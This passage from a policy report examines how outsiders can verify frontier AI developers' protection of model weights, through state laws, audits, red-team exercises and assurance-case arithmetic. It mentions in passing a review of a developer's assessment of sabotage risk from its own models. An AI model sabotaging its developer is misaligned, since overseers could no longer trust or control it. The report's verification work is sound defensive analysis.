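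But Anthropic must arrange such a review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and has major redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic itself judges whether a model could automate AI research. The board, the trust, the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy can determine that the redactions are major. The reviewers must be experts in evaluating dangerous AI abilities, which is a different skill from assessing security. Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could add a security specialist. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That review focuses on procedures rather than outcomes, so its findings could be favorable even in a year when someone stole the weights.

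### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) aims mainly at transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must address how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. That phrase probably means weights that the developer hasn't published, including those of models that people can use only online. The framework must also address the use of third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require an audit.

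New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has nearly the same list of topics, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Developers may redact a published document to protect their security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about following their framework. A developer that published a vague framework would therefore take less legal risk than one that published a precise framework and broke it.

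Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

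This is a real advance, but it has gaps as a check on weight security. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly means having a framework that covers the required topics and following it. A developer with modest security practices could describe them accurately, follow them and pass. The auditor needs access to experts in frontier model safety, but the law doesn't mention experts in computer security. The law also gives the auditor a right to "materials", which a developer could argue doesn't include permission to attack its servers. Even the state agency and the attorney general have a right only to a redacted report.

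The rules on reporting incidents in Illinois and New York also have a gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury or falls under another part of the definition. If a spy copied a model but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the developer might have no duty under these rules to tell the state. Outsiders therefore can't treat the absence of a report as evidence that nobody has stolen the weights, even if the developer obeys the law.

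In Europe, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but helps show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), largely on the Code's safety and security chapter. The sample policy calls for robust protection of a model's weights unless the model is less capable than every model anyone can download. This protection includes encryption, limits on unmonitored access and measures against insiders. The Code's list of security measures also includes outside security reviews and red-teaming. Signatories publish summaries of their policies and model reports where necessary, so the public may not see the results of those tests.

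| Rules | Publication | Independent audit | Attack tests of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | Framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | Yes, every year | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries where necessary | Outside evaluations of models, and security reviews among the listed measures | Among the listed measures |

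MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay in Illinois gives auditors about a year and a half to develop the expertise the law will require. They could use the time to agree on what an audit of weight security should include, since the law leaves the methods to them.

Congress has not passed a comparable law, though bills on frontier AI are pending. If it passes one, Illinois will let developers follow the federal law instead, provided it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires.

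### What developers have disclosed so far

Developers already disclose some outside security reviews, mostly conventional ones. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic list security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2 on their websites. These certifications, like a FedRAMP certification, need not cover the machines that hold the weights.

Brundage and colleagues found that reviews of weight protection and other security problems specific to AI were far less developed. The deeper outside reviews they describe mostly examined how models behave. METR, for example, read an unredacted version of an Anthropic document on the risk of sabotage by its models and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI let outsiders criticize drafts of its risk assessment for a model whose weights it was about to publish, so theft of the weights wasn't a concern. Google DeepMind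 often mentions outside assessors but doesn't name them.

None of these disclosures describes an outside team's attempt to steal a developer's weights and how far the team got. Developers may have commissioned such tests and kept them private, which would help security but give outsiders no evidence. The METR review shows that a developer can let an outsider read a secret document and say freely whether the public version is fair. Developers could do the same with a red-team report.

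### Checks between rival states

If the US and China agreed that their developers would protect powerful models from theft by criminals and terrorists, each government would want to check the other's developers, and neither would trust an auditor chosen by the other. But the inspectors would work for a state that the developer must also keep out. If an American company showed its alarms to Chinese inspectors, it would reveal how it detects theft to one of the most likely thieves.

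Arms control negotiators have had to convince governments that expect to be cheated for decades, and Brundage and colleagues borrow from them in designing AAL-4. Several independently selected teams would inspect buildings at short notice and interview staff. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and test the verification equipment by attacking it. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computers or a theft. An ordinary verifier could use some of these methods but would rarely need all of them, because it doesn't have to convince such a government.

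Other techniques could limit what the inspectors learn. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, so a data center could use one to send out a few agreed measurements without giving anyone a way in. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For instance, the company might prove that every account in an access log was on the approved list while keeping both private. These proofs are still too slow to use on a large scale, and they apply only to the records the company supplies.

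That limitation is serious for weights. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a copy of a model fits on a few disks, and Brundage and colleagues worry about someone carrying the weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Rival inspectors could perhaps confirm that a known data center is well guarded, but they would find it much harder to establish that no copy exists elsewhere.

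## Combining the evidence into one judgement

A verifier may find that the policy review was clean, the red team failed to reach the weights, and the monitoring data has two unexplained gaps. The verifier then has to decide how far to believe the developer. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft face the same problem with safety, and one method they use is the assurance case, a written argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it.

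### How an assurance case works

According to NIST's glossary page *assurance case*, SP 800-53A and SP 800-137 define the term in almost the same words, as organized arguments, backed by evidence, that particular claims about a system are true. The top claim rests on several sub-claims, and each sub-claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates what a piece of evidence measured from what it means. If a red team failed for six months, somebody still has to justify the step from that measurement to the much bigger claim that criminals can't get the weights. The paper also uses sideclaims, which state the conditions an argument depends on, such as that the sub-claims cover everything that matters. Problems that remain but seem small enough to accept go into the case as residual doubts.

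The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 sets out the parts that an assurance case must have. According to BSI's *Systems and software engineering*, it places no requirements on the quality of their contents. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that its assurance case meets the standard even if the evidence in it is poor.

### A short case for one model

Suppose a developer called Larch claims SL3 protection for its model L-1. Larch's top claim is that from January to June its defenses would probably have stopped crime syndicates, industrial spies and its own employees from getting a usable copy of the weights.

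| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|
| Larch knows every place that holds the weights | Purchase records, a walk through the data center, logs of who read the files | A copy on someone's laptop might not appear in any of these |
| Only people and programs that need the weights can read them | Software checked every account, and assessors tried to read the weights through training jobs | Software can't judge who needs access |
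| An outside attacker couldn't send out a full copy before the staff stopped the transfer | A cap on outbound traffic, planted test events, a red team that failed to take the marker file | Only one team tried |
| An employee with access couldn't carry out a copy | Two-person approval, searches at the door, an exercise with an employee playing the thief | Two employees might work together |
| All of this stayed true from January to June | Monitoring data and tamper-evident logs | Attackers' tools improved in the meantime |

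The sideclaim is that these five sub-claims cover every route open to such attackers. A verifier could check it against RAND's list of attack methods and would find that nothing in the table addresses a technician at the cloud company that owns the machines. Larch would then have to add a sub-claim or acknowledge an exception.

A defeater is a reason to think that part of a case is wrong. If an assessor discovers that 600 researchers can read the weights through training jobs, that defeats the second sub-claim until Larch fixes the problem and the assessor tests the fix. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto behind Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, recommends keeping a record of every defeater and what became of it. On this view, confidence should depend on how many serious objections people have raised and dealt with, so a case that lists none deserves suspicion.

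Developers usually write their own cases, which tempts them to collect arguments for the conclusion they want. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They criticize AI developers and researchers for writing cases that focus mainly on the moment of release and tend to argue that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. A case for L-1 should likewise explain how Larch designed its network to make theft difficult, and Larch should keep the case up to date until it deletes the weights.

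It is less clear that any of this improves judgement about security. In *Security Assurance Cases*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020) reviewed 51 papers and found plenty on why such cases matter, but little practical help with building them and little validation of the methods. Feakins and colleagues also warn that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. An outsider can still use Larch's case to find the sub-claim with the weakest support, which is hard to do from a pile of reports.

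### Comparing the five kinds of evidence

| Method | What it covers | What it misses | How easily the developer can stage it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation-based assessment | Policies, approvals, records, staff's accounts of their work | Access that nobody recorded, rules that nobody follows | Very easily | As soon as practice changes, though the documents may look the same |
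| Full SP 800-53A assessment with testing | Whether each chosen control works on the systems in scope | Systems out of scope, attacks that combine several small weaknesses | With difficulty if the assessor picks the systems and samples, easily if the developer does | When a tested control or system changes, which may be within weeks |
| Penetration test | Flaws that an attacker could exploit in named systems | Other systems, and usually staff and buildings | Fairly easily, through the choice of systems and testers | When someone changes the system or discovers a new flaw |
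| Red-team exercise | Whether one team can reach the weights, and whether anyone notices | Routes the team didn't try, stronger attackers | With difficulty if outsiders pick the team and dates, though one warning to the defenders can spoil it | Perhaps months, or sooner if attackers get much better tools |
| Continuous monitoring | Changes in whatever the developer measures | Anything without a sensor, controls that never worked | Easily, unless outsiders plant events and hold fingerprints of the logs | Within hours or days, but new data keep replacing the old |

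The times in the last column are rough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

An outsider who could have only two of the five should probably choose the full assessment and the red-team exercise, because the assessors check many controls across many systems and the red team follows a few routes all the way to the weights.

### From three results to one probability

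One way to combine the evidence is to ask how likely each result would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same comparison to judge whether evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The figures below for Larch are assumptions, because nobody has the data to measure them.

| Evidence | Chance of a clean result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio |
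|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| Red team | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 |
| Monitoring | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The 0.70 for documents reflects the record of organizations that passed assessments despite having serious weaknesses. An audit at one of the higher AI Assurance Levels should lower the numbers in the "false" column if it works as intended.

Suppose the outsider starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each clean result multiplies the odds by its ratio:

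1 × 1.36 × 2.67 × 1.50 ≈ 5.43

Odds of 5.43 to 1 equal a probability of about 84% (5.43 ÷ 6.43). The documents raise the probability from 50% to 58%, the red team raises it to 78%, and the monitoring raises it to 84%. Without the documents, the outsider would still reach 80%.

If the red team gets the marker file and the other two results are clean, the red team's ratio becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. The odds fall to 0.58 to 1, a probability of about 37%, because the red team's bad result outweighs the two good results from weaker methods.

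The figure isn't zero because Larch claimed only that its defenses would *probably* stop these attackers, so a good team could occasionally beat defenses that deserve the SL3 label. The verifier might also have given the team more access than a real thief could get. If Larch had claimed that such attackers *could not* get the weights, and the team had stayed within the limits of the claim, the figure would be zero however good the documents were.

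The answer depends heavily on how often a red team would come back clean when the claim is false:

| Chance that the red team is clean although the claim is false | Confidence after three clean results |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94% |
| 0.30 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 67% |

In the last row, the red team fails equally often whether or not the claim is true, so its result adds no evidence. The team's past record helps an outsider decide which row applies, but its failure alone doesn't, because a team with a high success rate can still fail several times.

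### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three methods' errors are independent. Suppose everyone worked from Larch's own list of systems, and the list left out an old research cluster with a copy of the weights. The assessors didn't ask about the cluster, the rules put it off limits to the red team, and the monitoring had no sensors there. All three results could be clean because of that one omission.

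To see how much this matters, suppose that when the claim is false, the only weakness is in a place like this in some share of cases. In those cases, the three methods give clean results as often as they would if the claim were true. Suppose also that each method's overall rate of clean results stays at the value assumed above.

| Share of false claims with a shared blind spot | Chance of three clean results if the claim is false | Confidence after three clean results |
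|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 84% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 79% |
| 30% | 22.2% | 75% |
| 37.5% (the most these rates allow) | 25.7% | 73% |

In the last row, the outsider ends at 73%, the same figure the red team's result would have given alone. With a 20% share, even a hundred more clean tests of the listed systems couldn't raise the figure above 83%, because every test would miss the same cluster. The outsider might learn more from an afternoon comparing the list with purchase records than from a second red team.

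In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled a safety claim about software that rested on both testing and mathematical proof. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. They caution that studies of backup systems have found real independence between the systems "extremely elusive", and the same may be true of evidence.

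They also found that good news can lower confidence. In another example, an expert began 99.6% sure that the software was reliable enough. After 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence dropped to 66.8%. The long run of successes had made the expert suspect the procedure that decided whether each test had passed, and therefore doubt the specification and the software too. Littlewood and Wright don't know whether real experts hold beliefs like these, and some of the numbers in their examples are extreme. But a developer whose alarms have been silent for three years should expect someone to ask whether the alarms work.

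### Adding up the sub-claims

The calculation for Larch combines three pieces of evidence for one claim. The five sub-claims have to be combined differently, because the top claim is true only if all of them are. If the outsider is 95% sure of each sub-claim and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77% (0.95^5). To be 95% sure of the top claim, the outsider would have to be about 99% sure of each sub-claim.

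Bloomfield and Rushby show that confidence in a conclusion depends heavily on how its sub-claims are related. In their example, three sub-claims have confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. If all three must hold, overall confidence is 55% under the most cautious formula and 61% if they are treated as independent. But if each is a separate argument for the same conclusion and their errors are independent, overall confidence is 99.7%. A developer that wanted a high number could get one by using the last formula when all the sub-claims must hold.

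Bloomfield and Rushby also rework an example in which a developer has to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week of an incident. Staff must detect the attack (an estimated 48% chance), revise the safety case (81%) and then remove the system (56%). Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that all of them succeed is about 22%. Stopping a theft in progress also takes a series of steps, and an alarm at night doesn't help if nobody has the authority to cut the connection then.

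### Should anyone use these numbers?

Many safety specialists doubt that confidence in an assurance argument can be calculated reliably. Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a method usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the method by experiment or against historical cases.

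*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom spoke positively of numerical methods. After trying one such method on part of an AI safety case, Barrett and colleagues expected high confidence to be very hard to reach even in the lowest-level claims, and harder still in a whole case.

Describing risk in words can also cause misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also give an example that supports critics of using numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

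The critics are right that nobody should print "84% secure" on a certificate. Larch's figure came from seven assumptions, and varying one of them moved it anywhere from 67% to 94%. The calculation is still useful for finding which assumption matters most. Here it suggests spending money on a better red team and a complete list of systems rather than on more documents. A verifier who publishes a probability should also publish the assumptions, so that readers can substitute their own.

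### Errors in weighing the evidence

Some controls matter more than others, so outsiders should ask whether each failure opens a route to the weights. Suppose one developer satisfies 98 of 100 controls and another satisfies 80. If the first developer's two failures are the cap on outbound traffic and the permissions of training jobs, its weights may be easy to steal. The second developer's 20 failures may all involve training records and paperwork.

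Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose there are 20 possible routes to a developer's weights, and the developer blocks 99% of attempts on 19 of them but only 10% on the last. The average is about 95%, yet a thief who finds the weak route has a 90% chance of success. Graydon and Holloway raised a similar objection to several methods of calculating confidence. In one of their examples, two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

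Bloomfield and Rushby reply that every sub-claim must first pass a logical check on its own, so a very weak one would stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average. They also consider the splitting example contrived, because smaller claims would normally have less evidence behind them. Checking each sub-claim first is a good rule for model weights. Weighted averages make some sense for accidents, but thieves seek out the weakest part of a system, so the outsider should look at the worst route before looking at any average.

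If the red team got in through a training job and Larch fixed that hole, the system may still have others. Until a new team has tested the repaired system, confidence closer to 50% seems more reasonable than 84%, which was the figure for a red team that failed. The documents and the monitoring also deserve less weight than before, because they looked clean while the hole was open.

A result for one Security Level also does not carry over to a higher one. RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, but a developer that does well at SL3 may still be far from SL4. Suppose an outsider accepts that Larch has reached SL3 and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has also reached SL4. If a team of ten would fail against SL4 defenses 90% of the time and against SL3 defenses 80% of the time, the team's failure raises that chance to only 22%. Larch would need evidence from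 much stronger tests before it could claim SL4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, but research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.
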